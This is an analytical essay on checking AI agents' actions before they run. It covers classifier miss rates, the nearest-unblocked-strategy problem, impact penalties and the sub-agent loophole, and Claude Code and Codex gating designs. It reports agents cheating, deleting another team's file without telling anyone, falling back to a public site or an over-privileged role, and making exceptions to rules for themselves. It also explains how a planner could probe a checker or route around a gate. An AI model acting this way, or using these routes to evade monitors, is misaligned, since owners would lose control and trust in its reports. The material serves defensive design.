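| 5% | 14% | 64% | 99% |
| 1% | 3% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% | 10% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A check that catches 95% of harmful plans is almost certain to let at least one through in 100 attempts. Some gates send a refused plan back for revision, as SafePred does, so even an agent that is only trying to finish its task may keep trying variations until one passes.

An owner can limit how many refusals a planner is allowed, but the gate can count only the plans it receives. If the planner has a copy of the checker, or can predict its verdicts, it can test 100 plans privately and submit one that will pass. The gate's records would then show a single attempt and no refusals.

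Attempts are often not independent. A fixed program returns the same result each time it receives the same plan in the same circumstances, so submitting that plan 100 times is no more likely to get it approved than submitting it once. If the program rejects a plan, it may also reject minor rewordings of it, in which case the formula overstates the risk.

The formula understates the risk if the planner learns from each refusal. Suppose that its chance of success is 5% on the first attempt, 10% on the second and 20% on the third. The chance that at least one passes is

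1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 32%,

which is more than twice the figure in the table. This creates a difficulty for the owner. Telling an agent why the gate refused an action can stop it from repeating a mistake, as Zheng and colleagues found, but the same explanation can help a planner get past a fallible checker.

How much a second checker helps also depends on whether its mistakes are independent of the first's. If each checker misses 5% of harmful plans and their mistakes are independent, only 0.25% of harmful plans will get past both. If a planner submits 100 harmful plans, the chance that at least one passes falls from 99% to 22%. If both checkers miss the same plans, the second catches no additional harmful plans.

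Using the same model as a checker several times is closer to the second case. When Pandit and colleagues took a majority vote of up to 16 quick judgements by one small model, the result was hardly better than a single judgement. Letting the model reason for longer raised its score from about 60 to 71 out of 100. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) combines different models instead. Simply pooling their scores was not reliable enough, because the scores were noisy and biased. The paper's method of combining them did better and reduced the gap between producing a correct answer and identifying it by 14.5% on average.

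A sound check avoids the problem because its miss rate is zero. No harmful plan will pass, however many the planner submits, as long as the check's assumptions hold. Explaining a refusal is also safer, since the planner can't get the forbidden effect through by rewording the plan.

The planner's only remaining option is to look for a false assumption, such as the assumption that all spending goes through the gate. The formula doesn't describe this search well, because a route around the gate either exists or doesn't, and a more capable planner is more likely to find one that exists. But once the owner finds and closes the route, no later plan can use it, whereas blocking one email that fooled an AI checker may leave many similar emails that would also fool it.

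### How each kind of check holds up

| Kind of check | Example in the database move | What a more capable planner could use | How well it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced bound | The $5,000 budget | A way around the gate, or a way to change its records | Very well, while its assumptions are true |
| Verified certificate | A proof that the conversion script never writes to the old table | A difference between the model and the real database | As well as the model matches reality |
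| Simulation | A trial run of the script on a copy | A way to tell the copy from the original, or harm that starts after the trial | Well against accidents, less well against deliberate evasion |
| Learned classifier | A model that looks for personal information in outgoing emails | Any kind of harmful text that the model fails to recognise | Worse as the planner improves |

Whether simulation holds against a more capable planner depends on how closely the trial matches the real run. If a script always does the same thing with the same inputs, and the trial uses exactly the inputs of the real run, the script will do the same thing in both. But a script that reads the date or downloads a file may receive different inputs in the real run. The owner can remove much of this risk by giving the script the same fixed date and no network access in both runs.

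A check near the bottom of the table may still be the only one available for a particular question. For example, a classifier can sometimes detect that an email reveals a customer's debts, which a budget cannot do. If the owner first applies the fixed rule against emails to unlisted addresses, the classifier only has to check emails to approved recipients, where a mistake is likely to do less damage.

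When the company replaces its agent with a more capable model, the $5,000 limit works as before. The owner should look again for ways around the gate, because the new agent may find one the old agent could not. The owner also has to measure the classifier's miss rate again, using harmful plans from the new agent. Qwen2.5-72B's miss rate more than doubled when it checked a stronger model, so a figure measured on the old agent's plans could be far too low.

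## Harm that takes a route no check covers

The truncated customer names get past all four previews of the database move by accident. A planner that keeps looking for ways to finish its task may find such gaps more often than by chance, because the previews block only the plans whose harm they cover.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates this problem with an AI whose goal is to make people happy. As the AI becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin, so its programmers add a penalty for that. The AI switches to cocaine. The programmers penalise every drug they can list, and the AI considers inventing a new one. When they forbid it to administer any mind-altering drug, it plans to build a separate machine that will, and later to pay people to do it.

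Let U₁ be the AI's original goal and X₁ the plan that best achieves it. The programmers dislike X₁, so they add a penalty P₁:

U₂ = U₁ + P₁.

P₁ is strongly negative for the plans the programmers thought to describe and zero for all others. The AI's new best plan, X₂, will probably resemble X₁, because plans close to X₁ score well for the same reasons X₁ did. Each patch seems to work until the AI can consider more options.

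Douglas Lenat's early program Eurisko behaved much like this. It designed fleets for a naval wargame, and found that damaged warships could trade places with undamaged ones held in reserve as fuel tenders. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, but Lenat reported that the changes created more loopholes than they removed. One loophole let a fleet sink its own damaged ship so that it would not slow the others.

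### Whether the argument applies behind a gate

Arbital gives three preconditions, and a planner whose plans go through targeted previews may or may not meet them.

This harm arises only if the AI searches for plans, since it may then replace a blocked plan with a similar one that serves the same purpose. Many agents do this by design. SafePred, for example, sends blocked actions back for revision. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that blocks risky actions while Claude looks for another route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to approve actions instead.

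Some agents barely look for another route after a check blocks them. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tests a gate built with the proof-checking language Lean, and one small model, Qwen3.5-2B, made 271 blocked calls that covered only 141 different actions. More capable models may be harder to stop. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) gave agents unanswerable questions and a search tool that could refuse them. With the refusals, three agents declined to answer in 83.7% of cases, up from 24.4%, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 declined in only 3.2%, up from 1.4%. The worst outcome in that test was a wrong answer, but an owner can't assume that an agent will stop trying after a refusal.

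The AI must also be working in a domain too rich for anyone to describe every similar plan. Arbital's counterexample is noughts and crosses. If a rule forbids playing in the centre, a person can examine the whole board and confirm that no other square is strategically equivalent. The restricted language for the database move, with its five operations, is closer to that board than a shell is. Checking an exact quantity also helps. Every dollar counts towards the $5,000 budget whatever the agent buys, so the nearest unblocked plan would have to use something free.

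The remaining precondition is that the AI has no exact account of what people value in that domain. A chess program has an exact definition of a win, so its programmers don't have to keep correcting it. Copying a table during the database move also has an exact test, which is that every row must match the original. If the planner aims to pass that test, even its second-best way of copying the table will produce a correct copy. But there is no such test for the broader instruction to "move the database without causing trouble".

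The argument therefore applies strongly to an agent that has a shell and a vague goal, and much less to one that fills in a template. Previews also have an advantage over the patches in Arbital's story because they check for effects, while most of the patches prohibit a particular means. A rule against heroin still permits cocaine, but a rule about who can read the data afterwards covers emails, uploads and shared folders. To get around that rule, the planner would need a different harmful effect, not just another way of producing the same one. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that prompts listing prohibited behaviour reduced cheating in security tests from 33.0% to 8.5% across 22 models, but that the cheating shifted towards another kind of shortcut.

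### Is a design that needs patches already broken?

Below Arbital's article, one reader replied that the problem is real but probably irrelevant. The reader thought that any design that maximises a stated goal and rules out bad solutions with improvised penalties looked "totally doomed" for many other reasons, so sensible developers would build something else. The article's author suspected that advanced systems would maximise something over a rich set of options anyway, and offered to make the preconditions explicit.

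The reply is a good reason not to rely on previews to make a badly aimed planner safe. It has less force when the planner mostly does what its owner wants and the previews catch its mistakes. If the planner produces another version of the same harmful plan after each new rule, the owner should replace the planner, because another rule is unlikely to help for long.

Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase and its owner adds a patch that forbids breaking white vases. The robot then breaks a blue one, then a red one. Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, proposed giving an AI many such patches as examples and having it infer the general rule, in this case not to break vases. He left open whether any set of examples would be rich enough for the AI to infer prohibitions that nobody had thought of. He also worried that the AI might learn to manipulate the person who writes the patches.

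Anthropic has measured something similar for the checker in Claude Code, its coding agent. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave Anthropic attacks that had got past the checker. Anthropic strengthened the checker, mainly by giving it more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened checker caught about half of the new attacks that the earlier version missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version caught.

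### Five kinds of gap

Unchecked channels differ in why the preview misses them, and therefore in what would close them.

| Kind of gap | Harmless illustration | What a preview would have to examine |
|---|---|---|
| A similar effect outside the definition | A shop refunds an e-book only until the buyer opens it, so reading removes an option | Effects of reading as well as of changing things |
| An effect split into small parts | A printer refuses jobs of more than 50 pages, so a teacher prints a 200-page handout in four jobs | The running total |
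| Harmless steps that combine | A gardener waters the lawn shortly before the automatic sprinklers come on, and soaks it | The result of all the steps together |
| Delay beyond the time window | Someone puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and it is still intact when the inspector looks | What will happen if nobody does anything else |
| Delegation | An employee without a storeroom key asks a colleague to fetch a box | Actions that the agent requests from others |

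The e-book example is based on a gap in current tests. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) points out that evaluations of side effects concentrate on calls that change something, and count an unnecessary read as a wasted call at most. It tests agents on cases where reading an item permanently prevents a change the agent needs to make. Reversibility Classes puts reading in its safest class, so a gate that relied on that rating would miss the loss. Covert channels also belong in this group.

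Splitting is the easiest gap to close if the effect can be measured and added up, as with the servers the agent rented five at a time. Combinations are harder because there is no single quantity to track. Suppose the agent renames the old customer table, which is reversible, and then creates an empty table under the old name, which destroys nothing. The forgotten billing system would find a table where it expects one, read no customers from it and send no bills. Even a reviewer who saw both steps would have to know about the billing system to see the problem.

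The example of the vase on the conveyor belt comes from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018). If a check compares the world immediately after the action with the world as it would have been without the action, the vase is intact in both. Looking two steps ahead would catch a break at the second step but miss one at the third. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the two futures at every later step, giving distant steps less weight. This requires a forecast, but a narrow one, because it assumes the agent does nothing further.

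Delegation can bypass a gate even when no agent intends to evade it. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies agents that bypass the intended workflow by doing one another favours, sometimes at the expense of an absent team. A penalty for harming the absent team reduced the share of risky favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents asking for help fell by the same amount. Automatic reports of errors further along the workflow seemed to help agents keep cooperating, but in safer ways. An owner's gate needs to treat a request to another agent or a person as an action with its own effects.

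### Ordinary problem-solving and deliberate rerouting

Developers want agents to get around obstacles. *SCOPE* (2025) counts as a defect more than 180 cases in which an agent kept retrying a blocked website without trying another source. *CostBench* (2025) removes tools partway through a task and tests whether the agent finds another path. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) gives an assistant credit for attempting a workaround when the user prefers one, even if the attempt fails.

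*AgentAbstain* (2026) tests for a different response. When a necessary tool fails and no proper alternative exists, the agent should report the failure, and it loses credit if it works around the problem and presents the result as complete. An agent trained mainly on the first kind of test could do badly on this one.

Anthropic reports a case inside the company in which Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive and, when the upload failed, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The automated check blocked this and asked the user what to do next. In another case, someone asked for read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account.

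Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that Claude was trying to evade a rule. The drive had failed, and no gate had refused the upload. The public site would have put the report somewhere people could open it, but those people would have been everyone instead of only the company's staff. A preview that looks up who can read files at a destination would stop this fallback without anyone having to judge Claude's motive.

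Motive matters more when the owner decides what to do afterwards. The owner can repair a failed drive, but may need to replace an agent that knowingly breaks rules. The trace can help separate the two cases by recording whether the agent met a fault or a prohibition, whether it acknowledged the prohibition, and whether it told anyone about the new route. AISI classes behaviour as cheating when a model goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly forbid, and treats its measured rates as lower bounds because its monitor can miss cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that in AISI's security exercises, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out prohibited actions after raising concerns about them, and Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

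Public reports suggest that users complain more often about AI agents doing too much than about agents cheating. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. A language model labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions and 6.0% as reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly). Nobody has verified the reports, and users may notice an unwanted deletion more easily than a faked result.

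### How much the choice of planner matters

Some planners take improper routes far more often than others. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent had to free space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

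The table combines rates from Gray Swan's site with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
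| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a developer's name is a poor guide to how often its models cheat. If a gate missed 10% of improper actions and each cheating run contained one, about one improper action would get through in 1,000 runs like Gray Swan's with GPT-6.2 Astra, and about 63 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Changing the planner could therefore prevent more harm than adding several previews. But the scenarios test for cheating on set tasks, and the rates don't measure how often a model would cheat on a database move or look for a way around a gate that had refused it.

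### Permitting only what is on a list

A danger missing from a blocklist may go unnoticed until it does damage. When an allowlist omits useful work, the owner usually learns at once, because somebody complains that the agent has stopped. Arbital therefore recommends keeping an AI within approved kinds of strategy instead of allowing every strategy except a few forbidden kinds.

In the Flowsh tests, agents with fixed allowlists completed about a fifth fewer tasks than agents with no restrictions. Like a restricted planning language, a fixed allowlist should hinder an agent only slightly in the database move and much more in open-ended research.

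People respond to these interruptions by widening the allowlist. Anthropic found that, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without approval. About 5% of users allowed every command. Another 43% allowed any command that starts a general-purpose language such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent because a Python program can do almost anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. An allowlist with such a broad rule excludes little, so Anthropic's automated check ignores these rules while it is running.

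Among business customers that adopted the automated check, people who use it complete about 25% more code submissions. This suggests that stopping for approval slows work considerably, although the most productive users may have been the first to switch.

### Refusing unknown effects

An owner can let the agent use a wide range of tools and refuse only actions whose effects the gate cannot classify. Reversibility Classes does this by treating an unfamiliar tool as irreversible. How much this hinders the work depends on how much of it requires unfamiliar tools, and on whether agents can recover from a refusal.

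In *LEANGUARD*, agents that received a bare refusal met the missing requirement and then repeated the call successfully for only 5.5% of refused actions. When the gate gave a reason with the refusal, this rate rose to 9.1%, and blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. Overall task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be due to chance. Some of the refused actions should have stayed refused, so not every unrecovered action was lost work.

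The agents in *LEANGUARD* could sometimes fix the problem by looking up a user or getting confirmation. When an effect is unknown, the agent has nothing to fix, because the gate has no information about what might go wrong. Someone has to examine the tool and classify it. This is a small burden on the owner for a tool the agent will use every day, but a large one for scripts that the agent writes once and discards.

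### Penalties for impact in general

A backstop could measure how much an action changes the world, without needing a list of bad changes. Researchers developed these measures as penalties for training agents, but a gate could also use them to block any action whose penalty is too high.

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, penalises an action for making states of the world harder to reach. Let R(s; x) measure how easily the agent can get from state s to state x, from 0 for impossible to 1. If s is the state after the action and b is the state that would have followed from doing nothing, the penalty is

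d = average over all states x of max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0).

If a room's state depends only on whether each of two vases is intact or broken, there are four possible states, and the agent can reach all of them while both vases are intact. After breaking one vase, it can no longer reach two of the four, so d = 2/4 = 0.5. After breaking both, it can no longer reach three, so d = 3/4 = 0.75. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can restore the earlier state, would give the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so an agent that had broken one vase would have no reason to avoid breaking the other.

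The agent's total score is its reward for the task minus β × d, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Breaking eggs is irreversible, but an agent told to make an omelette can still break them if the reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues also show that the choice of comparison state matters. An agent that compares the present with the moment it started has an incentive to stop a diner from eating sushi, because eating is irreversible too.

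Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replace states with goals. Let Qᵢ(a) be the most that the agent could achieve on some other goal i after taking action a, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The penalty is

λ × Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(∅).

The sums run over a set of other goals, which can be random, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In small grid worlds, five random goals were enough to stop an agent from pushing a crate into a corner where it would be stuck. In one test, an agent using the basic version still disabled its own off-switch, because the penalty compared the action with only a single step of inaction and so missed a shutdown that came later.

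The penalty can keep the agent from doing any useful work. In these grid worlds the agent earns 1 for reaching its goal, which also ends the run and leaves it unable to pursue any other goal. Every Qᵢ(a) is then 0, the fraction equals 1, and the agent's net reward is 1 − λ. If λ is greater than 1, the agent does better by never finishing. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later applied the method to larger game worlds with a single random goal and reported only a modest loss of performance.

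### Acting through a sub-agent

Armstrong objects that these penalties measure what the agent itself could do. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, a robot is rewarded when any robot presses a blue button, and is penalized if its own ability to reach a red button changes. The robot can build a second robot and leave the work to it. From then on the first robot does nothing, so comparing its action with doing nothing gives a penalty of zero, whatever the second robot does. Armstrong also describes ways to build the second robot without incurring a penalty at the start.

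He concludes that this largely defeats attainable utility preservation, which tries to limit the agent's power. Relative reachability holds up better because it requires the agent to keep enough power to reach many states, and building a helper does not remove that requirement.

Turner later proposed penalising an agent for becoming better at its own goal, which would close some of these loopholes, but acknowledged that Armstrong's objection still applied. The objection also applies without sub-agents. The penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can reduce it by restricting its own future actions. For example, a robot that makes itself unable to turn can walk straight past the red button without a penalty.

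A preview for self-replication would catch some of these cases, including the agent program in step 4 of the database move, but not all, because the helper need not be intelligent. Armstrong's example is a boulder that the robot sets rolling. The nearest equivalent in a company's cloud account is a scheduled script.

### A recent version and its price

Nobody could calculate reachability for every state of a cloud account. Overman and Bayati (2026) instead use weaker AI models as overseers in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. Each overseer scores a proposed action and a cautious alternative, and the penalty is the sum of the differences between each overseer's two scores. The system subtracts λ times this penalty from the planner's rating of the action and chooses the action with the highest result.

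After each action, the system adds 0.3 × (loss − target) to λ, where the loss is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if not. With a target of 5%, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a safe one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen safe actions cancel one harmful one, so the long-run rate of harmful actions settles at about one in 20.

Overman and Bayati tested this on 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each problem, with a different amount of effort for each solution. The least thorough solution was the cautious alternative. The most thorough had a 50% chance of being written under a secret instruction to insert a security flaw. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each solution.

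| Setting | Solutions used that contained a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Always the cautious alternative | 0% | 12.0% |

A 5% target halved the number of problems solved and gained only 2.3 points over always choosing the cautious solution. The first row overstates the useful work lost, because a solution with a planted flaw still counted as solved if it passed the project's tests.

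The method also has to detect harm before it can adjust λ. Overman and Bayati warn that it is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes and should supplement checks on individual actions. For example, if an owner has only one customer table, adjusting λ after the table is lost would be too late to protect it.

A general penalty could, in principle, catch the truncated names that the specific checks miss. While the old table exists, the company can still recover the full names, so relative reachability gives the faulty copy a small penalty. Deleting the old table makes the full names unrecoverable, which raises the penalty even though nobody listed truncation as a danger. This works only if the checker's model records that the two sets of names differ, and a checker with that information could just compare the rows instead.

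## Setting the gate and measuring its errors

Comparing the rows of two tables is fast and exact, so a gate can do it before every deletion. A model that judges whether an action is dangerous is slower and sometimes wrong. An owner who uses both kinds of check has to decide which actions each will examine, then measure how often dangerous actions still get through.

Auto mode, the automated check in Claude Code, is a useful example because its design and error rates are public. A second model, called the classifier, does the checking. Most of the figures come from tests that Anthropic ran or commissioned on its own product.

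### What skips the check, what the gate refuses and what a person decides

Most of an agent's actions don't need to go through a classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* divides actions into three tiers. Tools that can't change anything, such as text search, and commands the user has already approved through a narrow rule run immediately. Claude's file edits inside its current project also skip the classifier, because people can review them later. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and new sub-agents.

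This saves time, but an action that skips the check can still do harm. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks in running software systems. Of the actions that changed something, 36.8% were edits inside the project, so the classifier never checked them. In clean-up tasks, the agent often couldn't use the expected command, so it edited the files that record the system's state. The gate missed 92.9% of dangerous actions in those tasks. The database owner would have the same problem if the agent could edit a configuration file that another program later applied.

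Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a version of auto mode, as of November 2026, that narrows this gap. Edits to certain protected files, including Claude Code's own settings, now go to the classifier even inside the project. The classifier also blocks the agent from saving a deployment script to the shared repository if running the script later would send out a secret.

The owner then has to list what the gate should refuse. Auto mode has hard rules, which apply whatever the user wants, and soft rules, which the user can override. By default, sending private data to an outside destination breaks a hard rule, so a user who wants to do it has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Force-pushing, which overwrites the history of a shared code repository, breaks a soft rule. The user has to name the exact action to override that rule. In Anthropic's example, "force-push this branch"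 authorises a force-push, but "clean up the repo" does not.

Both kinds of rule are written in ordinary language for a model to interpret. Anthropic advises organisations to add a deny rule for anything that must never run, which Claude Code applies before the classifier. A limit that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push", is less reliable because the classifier rereads the conversation at each check, and the limit can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation.

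In the database move, installing the agent program at step 4 could break a default rule against starting an agent that runs with neither human approval nor a sandbox. Another rule forbids deleting stored data that Claude did not create, unless the user has named what to delete. The owner named the old table, so the rule would not block its deletion, even without a tested copy. The owner would have to add that requirement separately.

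Some decisions should go to a person. An "ask" rule makes Claude Code request approval before certain commands, whatever the classifier would have decided. These rules match the text of a command, so a rule for commands that begin with "git push" misses the same push with an option between "git" and "push". For the move, the owner might require approval for any increase in the budget, sharing any data with the contractor, and the final deletion, which Reversibility Classes would also send to a person.

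The gate also needs a default for when nobody answers. If Claude tries to delete a critical directory, such as the user's home directory, a terminal session shows an approval request with a two-minute countdown and refuses the command if nobody answers in time. After three unanswered requests, it refuses further such deletions without showing a request. Claude Code also refuses an action if the classifier returns no verdict, so a classifier outage stops work instead of letting unchecked actions through.

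### What the classifier receives

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking. If it clears the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, the second stage examines the same material and reasons step by step before deciding.

That material includes the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. It leaves out Claude's own messages, because Claude might argue persuasively for a bad action. It also leaves out the results of tool calls, because an attacker would plant text there.

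Anthropic compared this choice with two alternatives. When the classifier also received Claude's messages and the tool results, it caught fewer overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Leaving out tool results also removes useful facts. If Claude tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether Claude looked up the job's name or invented it. It also can't tell whether last night's trial restoration of the customer table succeeded. Software outside the agent's control can supply such facts. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved programming work, Claude Code now checks for such work itself and gives the classifier the result. An owner could supply the result of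 the trial restoration in the same way.

Sub-agents need an extra check. A sub-agent receives its instructions from the main agent, and those instructions look like a user's request, so everything it does appears authorised. Auto mode therefore reviews the task before the sub-agent starts, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user asked for. It also reviews the sub-agent's work at the end, but if it finds a problem then, it only adds a warning to the report.

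### What happens after a refusal

When the classifier refuses an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach instead of working around the block, so a false alarm usually leads to one extra attempt. A person takes over after three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session.

Three refusals in a row may mean that the classifier lacks information about the company's systems, or that the agent keeps trying to do something it shouldn't. The limit of 20 refusals rarely affects harmless work. If the classifier wrongly refuses 0.4% of harmless actions, as Anthropic measured, a harmless session would reach the limit after about 5,000 checked actions on average.

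Anthropic has changed what happens when an unattended run reaches either limit. In March 2026, such a run ended. By November, according to Anthropic, Claude kept working but did not carry out the refused action. A company that leaves the database move running overnight should therefore add its own stop, or the agent could keep trying until morning.

### How Codex differs

OpenAI's Codex starts in a sandbox, and a separate Codex agent reviews only requests to act outside it. The table compares the two designs, with the Codex information taken from OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

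| Decision | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What skips the check | Read-only actions, most edits in the project, commands under narrow allow rules | Anything the sandbox already permits |
| What the checker receives | User messages, most tool calls, standing instructions | User messages, the agent's visible messages, relevant tool calls and their results |
| Limit on refusals | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
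| What happens at the limit | A person approves actions; an unattended run continues | Codex stops work on the current request |

Codex's reviewer can use tool results and can look up missing facts itself, though it rarely does. This gives it more evidence than auto mode's classifier has, but also exposes it to any hostile text in those results. If a user approves an action the reviewer refused, the approval covers one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer can refuse it again.

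*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the workload with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280, and the reviewer received the other 720. It approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Without the reviewer, users would have had to answer all 720 requests.

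The same post gives the reviewer's recall, the share of dangerous cases it caught, on test sets that included synthetic cases:

- 90.3% for overeager actions, including unintended transfers of data and irreversible operations
- 99.3% for attacks through planted instructions that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data
- 96.1% on the hard version of MonitoringBench, a benchmark for checkers, where refusing any one action in a run counts as catching it

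When the second test also included destructive deletions and data tampering, recall fell from 99.3% to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say the additional misses were mainly cases the reviewer considered too minor to block, and that researchers often agreed. Even so, an owner worried about a customer table should look at the results for deletions first.

False-alarm rates also depend on which actions are counted. The reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests it received in a sample of real traffic, but the post also gives an approval rate of 99.93% across all actions, including those that never left the sandbox. The second figure would rise if the agent did more harmless work inside the sandbox, even if the reviewer stayed the same.

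### Auto mode's error rates

Anthropic tested auto mode in March 2026 on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, which it used to measure false alarms. The second was 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged later. The third was 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out private data.

| | False alarms, 10,000 real calls | Misses, 52 overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic leaks |
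|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but increases the number of dangerous actions that get through. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 calls are dangerous and that the rates for real actions apply.

| | Both stages | First stage alone |
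|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 0.004 × 9,990 ≈ 40 | 0.085 × 9,990 ≈ 849 |
| Dangerous calls missed | 0.17 × 10 = 1.7 | 0.066 × 10 ≈ 0.7 |
| Share of refusals that are correct | 8.3 ÷ 48.3 ≈ 17% | 9.3 ÷ 858 ≈ 1% |

Even with both stages, about five refusals in six are false alarms. The gate blocks only one harmless call in 250, but harmless calls far outnumber dangerous ones. If 100 calls in 10,000 were dangerous, about 68% of refusals would be correct with the same classifier.

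In this example, the second stage prevents about 809 false alarms and adds about one miss. Using the first stage alone makes sense only if one missed action would do more harm than roughly 780 false alarms. That is unlikely for routine programming, but it could be true of deleting the only copy of the customers' records. The gate's owner could therefore make it stricter for deletions than for other actions.

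In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, one user asked Claude to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of each fix outweighed its benefits. At a 17% miss rate, at least one of three independent attempts at such an action would get through about 43% of the time, so the limit of three refusals gives only modest protection.

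The classifier did much worse on the ambiguous tasks that Ji and colleagues designed. In these tasks the user's aim was clear, but the request didn't specify the exact target, how far the effects could spread or how much risk was acceptable. Auto mode missed 81.0% of dangerous actions overall, and 70.3% of those among the 160 actions that reached the classifier. The classifier's false-alarm rate on those 160 actions was 31.9%. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the kind of work tested, and do not claim that Anthropic's figure is wrong.

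The wording of the owner's request affects the miss rate. With "Tidy up the old customer data", the classifier has to infer which table the owner means, while "delete the table customers_old after the restoration test passes" names it. An owner should test the gate on requests like the ones the company's staff write.

### Whether people do better

The usual alternative is for a person to approve each action, but people who get many requests stop reading them carefully. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, which suggests that many users find the requests tiresome.

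Anthropic also ran a controlled study in which 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research company, did coding work in a test environment. In each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after answering 50 or more requests.

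Adding these testers to auto mode would have helped very little. They refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so the two together would have caught 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%.

People probably did worse in this artificial setting than they would at their own jobs. The testers knew they were in a study, though not what it was measuring. They were not working on their own projects, and approving the command did no damage. The study also did not test a careful administrator who receives one request a week. It supports using a classifier in place of constant approval requests, but doesn't show that a classifier is better than a person at deciding whether to delete a production database. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

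The company also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded each session for harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own modes and may have been doing different work in each. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't give the rate of harm across all sessions.

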